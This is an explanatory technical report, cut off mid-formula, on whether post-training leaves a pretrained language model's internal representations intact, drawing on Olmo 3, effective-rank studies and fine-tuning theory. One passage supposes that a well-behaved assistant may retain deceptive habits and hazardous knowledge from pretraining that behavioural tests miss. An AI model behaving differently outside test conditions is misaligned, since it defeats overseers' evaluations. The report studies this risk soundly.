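# Why post-training may leave a pretrained model's representations largely in place

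## The two stages of training and the claim about representations

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of it. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, they train the network to predict the next piece over a very large and varied body of text. In post-training, they train the resulting base model on much less data, and with other objectives, until it behaves as an assistant or as an agent that carries out tasks. A recurring idea in research on these models is that post-training mostly uses the internal representations formed in pretraining, changing how the model answers but leaving those representations largely in place. The idea matters for safety because developers do much of their work on honesty, refusals and obedience in post-training.

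### How a model computes and how training changes it

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the vector at a given position with information from earlier positions, does further arithmetic and adds the result back to that vector. The network uses the vector from the last layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

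A model's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes, and once training stops they stay the same for every text. Activations are the numbers that the layers produce from a particular text, so they differ from input to input. Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has about seven billion weights in 32 layers, and the vector of activations at each token position is 4,096 numbers long.

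Training adjusts the weights. Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The loss, a measure of error, is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 1.61. Calculus then yields the gradient, which tells for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The training program moves every weight a little the other way:

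new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

If the update raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.25, the loss falls to 1.39. Real training programs average the gradient over a batch of examples and rescale it before updating the weights. The data still affect the weights only through the gradient, and the learning rate largely determines how far the weights can move in one update.

### The stages of one documented model

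Companies rarely publish the whole training recipe for a model, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published nearly all of theirs, including the data and the saved weights from each stage. The figures below are for Olmo 3 7B Think, a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Its pretraining used 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. About three quarters of the tokens came from web pages, which the team sorted into 24 topics, from fashion to religion. At every position in every document, the training target is the next token. With about 4.2 million tokens per batch, the run took about 1.4 million updates.

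Midtraining continues next-token prediction on selected documents. For Olmo 3 this meant 100 billion tokens of better web text and a good deal of synthetic maths, code and question answering, followed by 50 billion tokens that included long documents. Ettinger and colleagues call the resulting model "Base". The name is a little misleading, because the team deliberately included instruction data (roughly 6 per cent of the midtraining tokens) and reasoning traces (another 8 per cent) to prepare the model for post-training. A comparison between this base model and the finished assistant will therefore leave out some of the assistant training.

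Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but it is usually computed only on the response tokens. Olmo 3 7B Think was trained on about 2.27 million examples, with reasoning and answers written by other language models. Around 72 per cent of the examples concern maths, science or code, and many prompts appear more than once with different solutions.

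Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each response y, let s(y) be the logarithm of the probability that the model now gives it, minus the logarithm of the probability that a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage gives it, divided by the length of y. Training then maximizes

log σ( β × [ s(preferred) − s(rejected) ] )

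where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, 5 in this case. The model improves its score by favouring the preferred response more than the frozen copy does. Ettinger and colleagues took their preferred responses from a model with 32 billion weights and the rejected ones from a much weaker relative with 0.6 billion.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own responses and a program scores them. The Olmo team's programs compared maths answers with a reference answer, ran tests on code, and checked whether responses obeyed constraints in the prompt. For general chat, the team used another language model to give the score, so not all of the reward is strictly verifiable. The model writes eight responses to each prompt, and the update depends on each response's advantage, which is its score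 minus the group's average. If two of the eight are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct response gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The update then makes the tokens in the correct responses more probable and the tokens in the wrong ones less probable. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient.

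| Stage | Data | Amount | Peak learning rate | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages (76%), academic PDFs (14%), code (7%), maths pages, encyclopedias | 5.93 trillion tokens | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | The true next token, at every position |
| Midtraining | Selected web pages and PDFs; synthetic maths, code, questions, instructions, reasoning | 100 billion tokens | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ | The same |
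| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | 50 billion tokens | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ | The same |
| SFT | Example responses, mostly maths, science and code | 45.4 billion tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | The next token of the example response |
| DPO | Pairs of responses from a stronger and a weaker model | 150,000 pairs | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | Which response in the pair is preferred |
| RLVR | About 105,000 prompts in maths, code, instruction following and chat | 1,400 updates on 512 responses each | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | One score per response |

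Post-training typically uses far fewer tokens than earlier training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's post-training data contains 45 billion tokens, under 1 per cent of the total from earlier stages. For SmolLM3, another open model, it reports 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, 3.2 trillion of midtraining and 37.5 billion unique tokens of post-training. If anything, token counts overstate the training signal from reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 RLVR updates used about 717,000 responses averaging over 10,000 tokens each, or more than 7 billion tokens in total, but each response has a single score, while a pretraining document has a target at every token.

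Learning rates also fall, though not always from one stage to the next. The peak rate in SFT is 1/6 of the pretraining peak, the DPO rate is 1/3,750 of it, and the RLVR rate is 1/300 of it. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the older and smaller OLMo 2 1B, the rate fell at each stage, from 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ in midtraining to 3 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ in DPO, and 5 × 10⁻⁷ in RLVR. That study's RLVR stage also kept the trained model close to a reference model by penalizing the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Ettinger and colleagues removed this penalty for Olmo 3 because it restricts the updates, and they report that training stayed stable without it.

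Post-training data are usually called "narrow". A narrow distribution covers a small part of the inputs and contexts found in pretraining. The Olmo 3 SFT data are narrow in this sense, but they include chat, safety prompts and nearly 100,000 multilingual prompts, so they are far broader than the single-topic datasets used in many fine-tuning experiments. Results from those experiments therefore may not hold for a full post-training run.

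### Representations, directions and probes

A representation is the vector of activations that a layer computes at a token position. Take an imaginary model whose vectors have two numbers instead of 4,096, and suppose that at the last token of four sentences one of its layers produces these representations:

| Sentence | Representation |
|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (2, 1) |
| Paris is in Italy | (2, −1) |
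| Rome is in Italy | (−2, 1) |
| Rome is in France | (−2, −1) |

The first number depends on the city and the second on whether the sentence is true, so the vertical axis is a truth direction, a line in activation space along which truth varies. In a real model, such a direction is nearly always a mixture of many coordinates. Researchers find it by training a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that predicts a property from activations. In this example, the probe would classify a sentence as true if its second number is positive. Representational geometry is the arrangement of the points relative to one another, meaning their distances, their angles and the directions in which they vary. Here, changing the truth value moves a point by 2 units and changing the city moves it by 4.

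Suppose further training rotates all the points by 90 degrees, so that (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2). The distances between points stay the same, and a newly trained probe would find truth as easily as before. But the old probe would now separate Paris from Rome. Researchers could therefore report either that nothing had changed or that the truth direction had gone, depending on whether they measured distances or reused the old probe.

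Training could also leave all four points alone and change the readout, the computation in a later layer that turned a positive second number into the answer "yes". If training reversed the readout, the probe would remain perfect while the model got every question wrong. A successful probe shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Researchers usually test whether it does by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the answers.

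### From superficial alignment to a claim in four parts

The claim's best-known predecessor is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* alongside an experiment with only 1,000 training examples. The hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". By alignment they mean what this report calls post-training, and by a subdistribution of formats they mean something like the style of a helpful assistant, which is one of many styles the base model can produce. They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

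In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) extend this idea from abilities to conduct. They argue against treating a base model as neutral material that acquires its values only after pretraining. They reason that because pretraining typically accounts for most of the computation and data, "early-acquired tendencies may be difficult to overwrite". They also cite work by Ji and colleagues (2025) on "alignment elasticity", a tendency of models to resist further training and revert to behaviour from pretraining. They call what survives the alignment prior, meaning the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws on when it plays a given persona (a character or kind of speaker, such as "an AI assistant").

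The argument from quantity is only suggestive. A large amount of early training does not by itself make the result hard to change, since a short run at a high learning rate can do a lot of damage. Post-training's share of computation is also growing. Ettinger and colleagues put base-model training at over 90 per cent of their computation, but they later ran reinforcement learning on their 32-billion-weight model for another 21 days on 224 processors. That extension took about 4,700 processor-days (21 × 224), compared with roughly 41,000 for pretraining the same model.

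Neither hypothesis is about activations, strictly speaking. Zhou and colleagues write about knowledge and capabilities, and Tice and colleagues about tendencies to behave. Persisting representations would help to explain both, but the explanation has several steps, and any of them could be wrong while the others are right:

1. Reach: a gradient from narrow data changes only some directions in the model and leaves the others nearly untouched.
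2. Step size: the post-training objective, with its usual settings, permits only small steps.
3. Persistence: representations measured after post-training therefore still resemble those of the base model.
4. Influence: the representations that persist still govern what the model does.

Training with limited reach can still move a few directions a long way. Even when the steps are small, thousands of them can add up, and a slight shift in the right place may change many answers. Representations might persist for a separate reason, which is that an assistant needs much the same knowledge of grammar, cities and arithmetic as a predictor of web text, so post-training may do little to change them. Influence is the hardest of the four to establish, because a representation can survive intact while the model's answers no longer match what it encodes, as the flipped readout shows.

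A stronger claim, that post-training *cannot* fully rewrite what pretraining built, is defensible only for post-training as developers practise it, at learning rates and durations that keep the model useful. A developer who trained for long enough at a high enough learning rate could overwrite almost anything, but doing so would ruin the model.

If all four parts hold, an assistant that behaves well may still retain unwelcome things its base model learned, such as hazardous knowledge or the habits of deceitful machines in the fiction it trained on. Behavioural tests would show only how the readout works under test conditions, and an unusual prompt or a little further fine-tuning might cause the older material to influence behaviour again. Developers would then have good reason to attend to what goes into pretraining as well as what comes after it. If representations persist without governing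 behaviour, the danger is smaller but remains, because anyone who can retrain the weights may be able to reconnect those representations to behaviour.

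## How representations form in pretraining, and how their spectrum moves afterwards

Whether representations persist through post-training depends partly on which representations the model formed in pretraining and when they stabilized. Some researchers study this by measuring the weights of real models saved at many points in training. Others train small models on an artificial problem whose true structure they already know.

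### Effective rank

Suppose a researcher runs several thousand texts through a model and records one representation for each, as a point in activation space. The researcher then finds the direction along which the points vary most, the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on for every dimension. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues of the points' covariance matrix, and the full list of eigenvalues is the spectrum.

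Effective rank condenses the spectrum into one number. Divide each eigenvalue by their total to get its share of the variance, pᵢ, and compute

effective rank = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, which is largest when they are equal. For a cloud in four dimensions:

| Shares of variance | Entropy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 4.00 |
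| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.28 | 3.60 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 | 2.56 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.18 |

All four clouds extend in four dimensions, but the last is nearly a line. The formula doesn't depend on what each direction represents. It describes the spectrum of the activations, which is different from the singular values of the weight matrices.

### Three phases in pretraining

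In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) computed the effective rank, which they call RankMe, throughout the pretraining of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, with 160 million to 12 billion weights. At each checkpoint they ran 15,000 passages of web text through the model and took the last layer's representation at the last token. The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank fell, rose and fell again.

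The effective rank fell quickly during warmup, the short period when the learning rate is still rising. The models could do very little at this point. Li and colleagues print a sample from an early OLMo-2 7B checkpoint that begins "The sky was a dark, dark, dark" and continues in the same way. The effective rank then grew two- to threefold in what they call the entropy-seeking phase. In the compression-seeking phase that followed, it shrank again as variance gathered along the strongest directions. The largest OLMo-2 model in the study showed signs of another expansion and contraction late in training. The pattern also appeared in the middle layers and persisted when the team changed the dataset or passage length.

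The phases roughly match changes in what the models had learned. Li and colleagues compared each model's probabilities with those of a lookup program, which predicts the next token from the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the pretraining data. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, 89 per cent of those runs were five tokens or shorter, so agreement with the program mostly reflects knowledge of short phrases. Agreement peaked towards the end of the expansion, then levelled off or fell slightly. Most of the gain in TriviaQA accuracy came later, during the contraction, while accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases. Li and colleagues infer that models learn short phrases first and longer dependencies afterwards. That seems plausible, but many things change together during training, and they call their findings primarily correlational.

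To explain the phases, they analysed a much simpler model in which one matrix turns inputs into features F and a second matrix W turns features into a score for each token. Let A hold the errors, with a row for each example and a column for each token. An entry is the predicted probability, minus 1 if that token is the right answer. Under gradient descent with learning rate η,

change in F = −η A Wᵀ

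change in W = −η Fᵀ A

Each matrix therefore changes in proportion to the other. If they start in balance (FᵀF = WWᵀ), they stay in balance and share the same directions in feature space. The strength σᵢ of a direction then changes by

change in σᵢ = −η gᵢ σᵢ

where gᵢ measures how the current errors line up with that direction. For the same gᵢ, a direction of strength 2 changes twice as much as a direction of strength 1. Frequent tokens supply most of the errors at the start, so the model learns to separate them first. Rare tokens come later, and because there are more tokens than dimensions, the model has to fit them into directions it already uses. Equal proportional growth in every direction would leave the shares of variance as they were, so the contraction also requires the errors to line up better with the strong directions than with the weak ones.

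When Li and colleagues made all tokens equally frequent, or gave the model about as many dimensions as tokens, the contraction disappeared. Their analysis suggests why later training might build on directions that pretraining made strong, which would help the pretrained representations persist. However, it assumes that learning from one example never changes the output for another. Li and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, and it rules out the interference through which narrow training could damage unrelated abilities.

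Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows that a direction's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance. Keeping only the 10 strongest directions cut the SciQ accuracy of OLMo-2 7B from 0.970 to 0.155, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Keeping 50 gave 0.308. Removing the top 10 and keeping the rest left accuracy at 0.966, and removing the top 50 left it at 0.970. Five other models behaved similarly. The model can evidently do without its strongest directions on this test, so most of what it needs must lie in the many weak ones. The results don't support Li and colleagues' broader conclusion that the model needs its entire spectrum.

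### The spectrum of one model in post-training

Li and colleagues then tracked the effective rank of Tülu 3.1 8B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from the base model Llama 3.1 8B. The rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR.

For DPO, they point to the loss, which resembles the contrastive losses used to train vision models. Those losses reward a network for telling a matching example from a non-matching one, and they tend to spread representations over more dimensions. For SFT, they suggest that the model is memorizing individual instructions. They tested this on a different model, OLMo-2 1B, by taking checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and fine-tuning each one on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations between people and an assistant. Later checkpoints reached a lower loss on unseen conversations from that collection, but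 on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, the loss levelled off or rose slightly.

They also compared these models with versions fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm, using another language model as the judge. The win rate of the Anthropic-HH versions fell from 14 to 9 per cent as pretraining went on. They take this to mean that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to its fine-tuning data, which conflicts with the view that more pretraining makes a model harder to move. But the comparison favoured the AlpacaFarm versions, because AlpacaFarm tuning prepares a model for the benchmark that supplied the prompts, so those versions may simply have improved faster. These results also don't establish that memorization caused the rise in Tülu's effective rank.

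For RLVR, they measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, its pass@16 on that problem is about 15 per cent and its pass@256 is about 92 per cent, so pass@k with a large k reflects rare successes. On AMC-23, a set of competition maths problems, the model after 2,400 steps of RLVR scored higher than its DPO starting point at pass@16 but lower at pass@256. Reinforcement learning seems to have made common solutions more common and some rare ones rarer. This result figures in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning can add new abilities.

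Li and colleagues say that the shrinking spectrum may explain the loss of variety, but their evidence comes from one sequence of training stages, which they could not repeat with different random seeds. RLVR also came last and used different data from SFT and DPO, so its objective is only one of several possible reasons for the fall in effective rank.

The choice of layer and token also matters. The last layer directly determines the next-token probabilities, which post-training is meant to change, so one would expect its representations to move even if every earlier layer kept its concepts intact. The team's layer-by-layer check covers only pretraining, so it doesn't show where in the network post-training had its effect. A last-token measure may also miss information the model holds at earlier positions, such as what it represents about a person where the text names them.

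The measurement counts against a strict version of the idea that post-training has limited reach. The passages were ordinary web text, which looks little like the chats and maths problems used in post-training, yet the effective rank still changed. Post-training must therefore have affected how the model processes text well outside its narrow training distribution.

### A small world with a known map

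Nobody knows how a language model ought to represent the world, so Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on a world with a simple known structure, the map positions of 5,075 real cities. Each city was named by a random number. The models never saw the cities' coordinates, only lines of text such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which gives the distance between two cities. The other tasks asked for the area of a triangle, an angle, a compass direction, a perimeter, whether one city lay inside a shape formed by others, and whether two line segments crossed. The models had six layers and used vectors of 128 numbers, which made them far smaller than commercial systems.

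When Park trained a separate model on each task, linear probes could recover the cities' coordinates from the activations in every case except the crossing task, which a model could not learn when trained on it alone. The layouts still differed a good deal. Cities formed thread-like shapes in the distance model, a surface in the angle model and separate clusters in the compass model. Each layout was nearly fixed after about 15 per cent of training, while the loss continued to fall and accuracy to rise. The layout apparently formed first, and the models learned to use it over most of their training.

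If language models did the same, much of the geometry would be in place long before post-training. This is open to doubt because the evidence for early saturation comes largely from looking at plots of the directions with the most variance, and the SciQ experiment shows how much can depend on directions with less variance. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, also found continued change in real language models with about a billion weights. They used a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features, to see which features appear, persist or fade. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

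In Pythia 1B, accuracy on this task rose from about chance after 128 million tokens to over 90 per cent after 4 billion, and was still at about that level after 286 billion. The features behind it kept changing. After a billion tokens, some of the important ones detected word fragments such as "-ans" and "-ists". By the end, some detected prepositions and nouns formed from verbs. In OLMo 1B, accuracy was mostly flat after 33 billion tokens, but the activations in the middle layer kept changing up to 3 trillion. In Park's models, by contrast, the layout settled before accuracy did. Bayazit and colleagues caution that labelling features involves judgement and that their estimates of influence are approximate. Even so, early saturation of representations seems to belong to small, closed settings, and it would be unwise to assume it for language models.

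### What a breadth of tasks contributes

Park's most relevant result for pretraining concerns models trained on several tasks at once. The study compared pairs of models using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA builds a table of inner products between every pair of city vectors in each model, then scores how well the two tables agree. A score of 1 means the two arrangements of city vectors match apart from rotation and overall scale.

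The score was as low as 0.48 between models trained on different single tasks, excluding the models that failed to learn the crossing task. It averaged about 0.85 in the later layers between models trained on two or three tasks each, even when the two models had no task in common. Every run processed 42 million lines, so longer training cannot explain the difference, although the models with more tasks saw fewer repeated lines. Models could learn the crossing task when they were also trained on any other task. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the directions with the most variance showed a recognizable world map without a probe.

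A likely explanation is that many layouts work for one task, and each additional task rules some of them out. Predicting web text requires far more varied information about cities, people and objects than fitting a narrow dataset does, so pretraining should constrain the geometry much more tightly. This explains how a shared layout forms but doesn't guarantee that it will last, because once training on the broad data stops, the loss doesn't penalize updates that harm only the tasks missing from the new data.

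Park then added 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the Atlantic Ocean and fine-tuned the seven-task model on 100,000 lines that mentioned them, at a thirtieth of the pretraining learning rate. The fine-tuning data also included 20,000 of the original lines, to prevent forgetting, and a few examples of every task. Since the old answers all remained correct, a model with one coherent map should have been able to add the new cities to it and use them in every task.

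How well the model used the new cities depended on which task introduced them. Fine-tuning on angles improved performance with the new cities on all the tasks, whereas fine-tuning on distances taught the model to use them only for distances. Park then fine-tuned on pairs of tasks and expected each pair to do as well as the better of its two tasks, but pairs that included distance tended to do worse.

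A probe trained on ordinary cities located the new cities fairly well after fine-tuning without the distance task. When fine-tuning included that task, the probe's errors on the new cities were nearly ten times larger, although the model's representations of the ordinary cities still gave their positions accurately. The mid-ocean location did not cause these errors, because a model that had seen Atlantis from the start of pretraining placed it as well as anywhere else. The same problem occurred in a model with about four times as many weights.

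The distance task had also produced the most unusual layout when trained alone. Park hypothesizes that the task's gradients store new cities in parts of the activation space that the other tasks do not use, but does not identify the mechanism. This result complicates the claim that representations persist through post-training, because an old map can survive fine-tuning while new knowledge is stored where most of the model's abilities cannot use it. How often this happens in large language models is an open question.

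### Why a moving spectrum is weak evidence of rewriting

Tülu's effective rank changed at every stage of post-training, but this doesn't prove that post-training rewrites concepts, because effective rank can change while concepts stay in place. For example, if training halves every point's coordinate along the strongest direction of the cloud with shares of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, the variance along that direction falls to a quarter of its former value. The shares become roughly 0.37, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.21, and the effective rank rises from 2.56 to 3.87, but every concept is still where it was. If a model's truth direction were one of the three weaker ones, an old truth probe would give the same answers as before.

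A steady spectrum doesn't prove that the representations have persisted either. Rotating all the points, as in the earlier example of Paris and Rome, leaves the effective rank unchanged but makes the old truth probe useless.

The Tülu measurements show that post-training redistributes variance in the last layer, even on web text, but they don't show whether the model gained or lost any concept. To find out whether post-training rewrote a concept, researchers would have to follow it from one checkpoint to the next, as Bayazit and colleagues did for grammar in pretraining, and then check whether the model still uses it.

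## Which parts of a network a gradient from narrow data can change

In simple cases, we can prove which parts of a network a gradient from narrow data can change. When plain gradient descent trains a single layer on such data, some directions in the layer's weights stay exactly the same, and a few lines of algebra show which ones. Transformers follow this rule only loosely, so researchers who want to keep new training from affecting old abilities usually have to enforce it.

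### The rule for a single layer

Most of a language model's weights belong to matrices that multiply a vector of activations. Take one such matrix W, with input x and output Wx. The error signal δ tells how fast the loss would rise if each number in the output rose. The weight in row j and column k multiplies the kth number of x and adds the result to the jth output, so its gradient is δⱼxₖ. A training step on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, with learning rate η, therefore changes the whole matrix by

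ΔW = −η Σ δᵢ xᵢᵀ

and changes the layer's output for any vector u by

ΔW u = −η Σ δᵢ (xᵢ · u)

The dot product xᵢ · u measures how much a training input overlaps with u. If u is orthogonal (at right angles) to every training input, the layer's response to u does not change. Otherwise the change grows with the overlap. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, derive this relation and note that it also holds in networks with non-linear units and other losses, where only the calculation of δ differs.

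A small network shows what the rule protects. It computes f(x) = vᵀBx, where B turns two inputs into two features and v reads out a single number. There is one training example, e₁ = (1, 0), with a target of 3. The loss is ½(f − y)², where y is the target, and the learning rate is 0.1. The network's first answer is 1, so f − y is −2. The gradient for B is −2 in both entries of the first column and zero in the second column, and the gradient for v is (−2, 0). One step has these effects, including on e₂ = (0, 1), which is not in the training data:

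| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| B | [[1, 0.5], [0, 1]] | [[1.2, 0.5], [0.2, 1]] |
| v | (1, 1) | (1.2, 1) |
| Features of e₁ | (1, 0) | (1.2, 0.2) |
| Features of e₂ | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Output for e₁ | 1 | 1.64 |
| Output for e₂ | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Cosine between the two feature vectors | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The features of e₂ stay the same because e₂ is orthogonal to e₁. The model's output for e₂ still changes, because the readout v has changed and the two inputs have overlapping features. The geometry also changes, because the features of e₁ have turned towards those of e₂. An input of (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with e₁ by 0.6, would have its features shifted by (0.12, 0.12), or 0.6 times the shift for e₁. So even where the rule holds perfectly, it guarantees only that one layer's response to certain inputs stays the same, and the model's answers to those inputs can still change.

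### How a limited reach can do harm

Fine-tuning can do damage because it changes the features of only some inputs. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found such a case in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They analysed a larger network of the same form, vᵀBx, whose training inputs span only part of the input space. Pretraining has made B nearly ideal, while v is new and starts at random or at zero. Gradient descent then changes the features of inputs inside the span but not those of inputs at right angles to it. They call this feature distortion.

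Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the error for data that extends outside the span. When the pretrained features are good enough, this bound is above zero throughout training, so early stopping cannot eliminate the error. The features outside the span are still the original ones, so v has to come close to the readout that suits them to answer correctly there. But v starts far from that readout, and gradient descent changes v and B together. By the time v is close, the features inside the span have changed so much that v no longer suits them, so some inputs must get wrong answers. Training v alone (linear probing) avoids this problem and reaches zero error when the features are perfect.

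Kumar and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, using ten sets of test images that differed from the training images. On average, full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on images like those in training (85.1 against 82.9 per cent) but worse on the ten sets that differed (59.3 against 66.2 per cent). The gap was widest when they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings: full fine-tuning scored 55.5 per cent and linear probing 79.7. Full fine-tuning did better on two of the ten sets, both of which closely replicated the training data.

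They also measured how far the features moved. In one dataset, the training images included black bears and sloth bears, and the test images of unfamiliar kinds included brown bears and polar bears. Full fine-tuning moved the features of the familiar kinds by 0.0188 on average and those of the unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167. The familiar kinds moved more, as predicted, but the unfamiliar kinds moved 89 per cent as far, whereas in the linear theory features outside the span would not have moved at all. Pictures of different bears have a lot in common, but fine-tuning this deep network still changed features well beyond those of its training data.

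Kumar and colleagues propose training v first and then fine-tuning everything. With a good readout in place, the error signals are small and change the features less. This gave the best average accuracy on both kinds of images (85.7 and 68.9 per cent), and the features moved less than a tenth as far.

Post-training a language model is usually closer to this remedy than to fine-tuning with a random readout, because the model keeps its pretrained output layer. The theorem's lower bound vanishes as the starting readout approaches the ideal one. The theorem therefore gives less reason to expect damage in a chat model than in an image classifier with a new last layer.

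### From one layer to a transformer

In a transformer, every token position supplies an input vector to every layer, so a modest amount of text provides many training vectors. In reinforcement learning, a single Olmo 3 response has over 10,000 tokens, so its input vectors could in principle span all 4,096 dimensions, leaving no direction orthogonal to the training inputs.

Narrow data can still change a layer's response to some directions more than others. Suppose the fine-tuning inputs have 100 times as much energy (total squared size) along direction a as along direction b. Their typical overlap with a is then 10 times as large. If the error signals are unrelated to the inputs, the layer's response to a also changes about 10 times as much. But real errors may depend on the inputs. If the model makes its worst mistakes on the few tokens that point along b, its response to b may change considerably.

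The strict rule still holds for the table that assigns an input vector to each token. Looking up a token amounts to multiplying the table by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and these vectors are orthogonal for different tokens. Under plain gradient descent, a token that never appears in the fine-tuning text therefore keeps its old input vector, provided the model has a separate output table. The output weights of absent tokens do change, because the model gives every token some probability at every position, and any probability given to a wrong token counts as an error.

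The rule is even less reliable in deep networks because it assumes that each layer's inputs stay fixed. After the first few updates, that is true only at the bottom of the network. If an early layer changes its response to an unrelated text even slightly, later layers receive different inputs for that text, and their outputs can change even if their own weights have not.

The optimizer also affects what a gradient can change. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's update according to past gradients. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) treats Adam's early steps as using only the sign of each weight's gradient. For one training input x, the update therefore depends on the signs of x instead of x itself. Suppose x = (2, 1) and another input is u = (1, −2). Their dot product is 0, so plain gradient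 descent on x would not change the response to u. The signs of x are (1, 1), and their dot product with u is −1, so the sign-based update changes the response.

Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at each step, regardless of the training inputs. For example, with a decay setting of 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 steps would shrink the response to a direction unaffected by the gradient by about 5 per cent.

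### How much of the activation space a body of text fills

If most fine-tuning data occupied a small part of activation space, fine-tuning would change little about how the weights act on the rest. Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, measured this in Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion weights, after reinforcement learning on maths problems. They collected the inputs to several weight matrices while the model wrote out its reasoning, and found the strongest directions that together held 99 per cent of the energy. The table shows how many directions were left over for the attention matrices, which combine information across positions, and the feed-forward matrices, which expand each vector and shrink it again.

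| Matrices receiving the input | Dimensions | Left over, layer 0 | Left over, layer 24 | Average of six layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (query, key, value) | 2,048 | 1,378 | 407 | 702 (34%) |
| Feed-forward, expanding | 2,048 | 1,037 | 259 | 597 (29%) |
| Feed-forward, shrinking | 11,008 | 7,028 | 1,701 | 4,960 (45%) |

Fang and colleagues emphasize the dimensions left unfilled, but in their measurements competition maths alone fills more than half of the dimensions on average and 80 to 87 per cent in layer 24. Post-training data that mixes maths, code and chat presumably fills more.

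Other measurements suggest far fewer occupied directions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions for a Llama model and 127 to 139 of 2,048 for a Qwen model. These figures are counts of singular values above a fixed cut-off, measured over 200 prompts. If each prompt supplied one vector, the count could not have exceeded 200 for any model. The paper calls the remaining directions "semantically inert", which is hard to reconcile with how well OLMo-2 7B answered science questions without its 50 strongest directions.

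Interference depends on how much the new text overlaps with everything else the model handles. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) compares the 50 strongest directions of two collections of text in a language model's representation space. About 18 of the angles between the two sets were below 30 degrees, and more than a third were above 45 degrees. At 30 degrees, a direction has three quarters of its squared length inside the other collection's space, and at 45 degrees it has half. An update driven by one collection would therefore affect much of the other, though not evenly.

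Some evidence suggests that narrow training mainly affects how a model represents text similar to its training data. *Less is More* (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older model that predicts masked words, on dialogues. The local intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions neighbouring representations spread along, fell for the dialogues and barely changed for Wikipedia and Reddit text. But this measure, like effective rank, can miss a rotation. Tülu's effective rank on web text also did change, so the RoBERTa result may not carry over to a full post-training run.

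*ZO-Act* (2026) offers similar but limited support. It reports that the strongest direction in the inputs to three attention layers of Llama-3-8B, which is only one of 4,096, hardly moved during full fine-tuning on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

### Confining updates to unused directions

Research on continual learning, which trains one network on a series of tasks, has turned the rule into a method. After each task, Saha and colleagues run sample data through the network, record the inputs to each layer and store the directions that hold most of the energy. During the next task they remove the part of each gradient that lies along the stored directions. With the stored directions as the columns of a matrix M, a gradient G becomes

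G − G M Mᵀ

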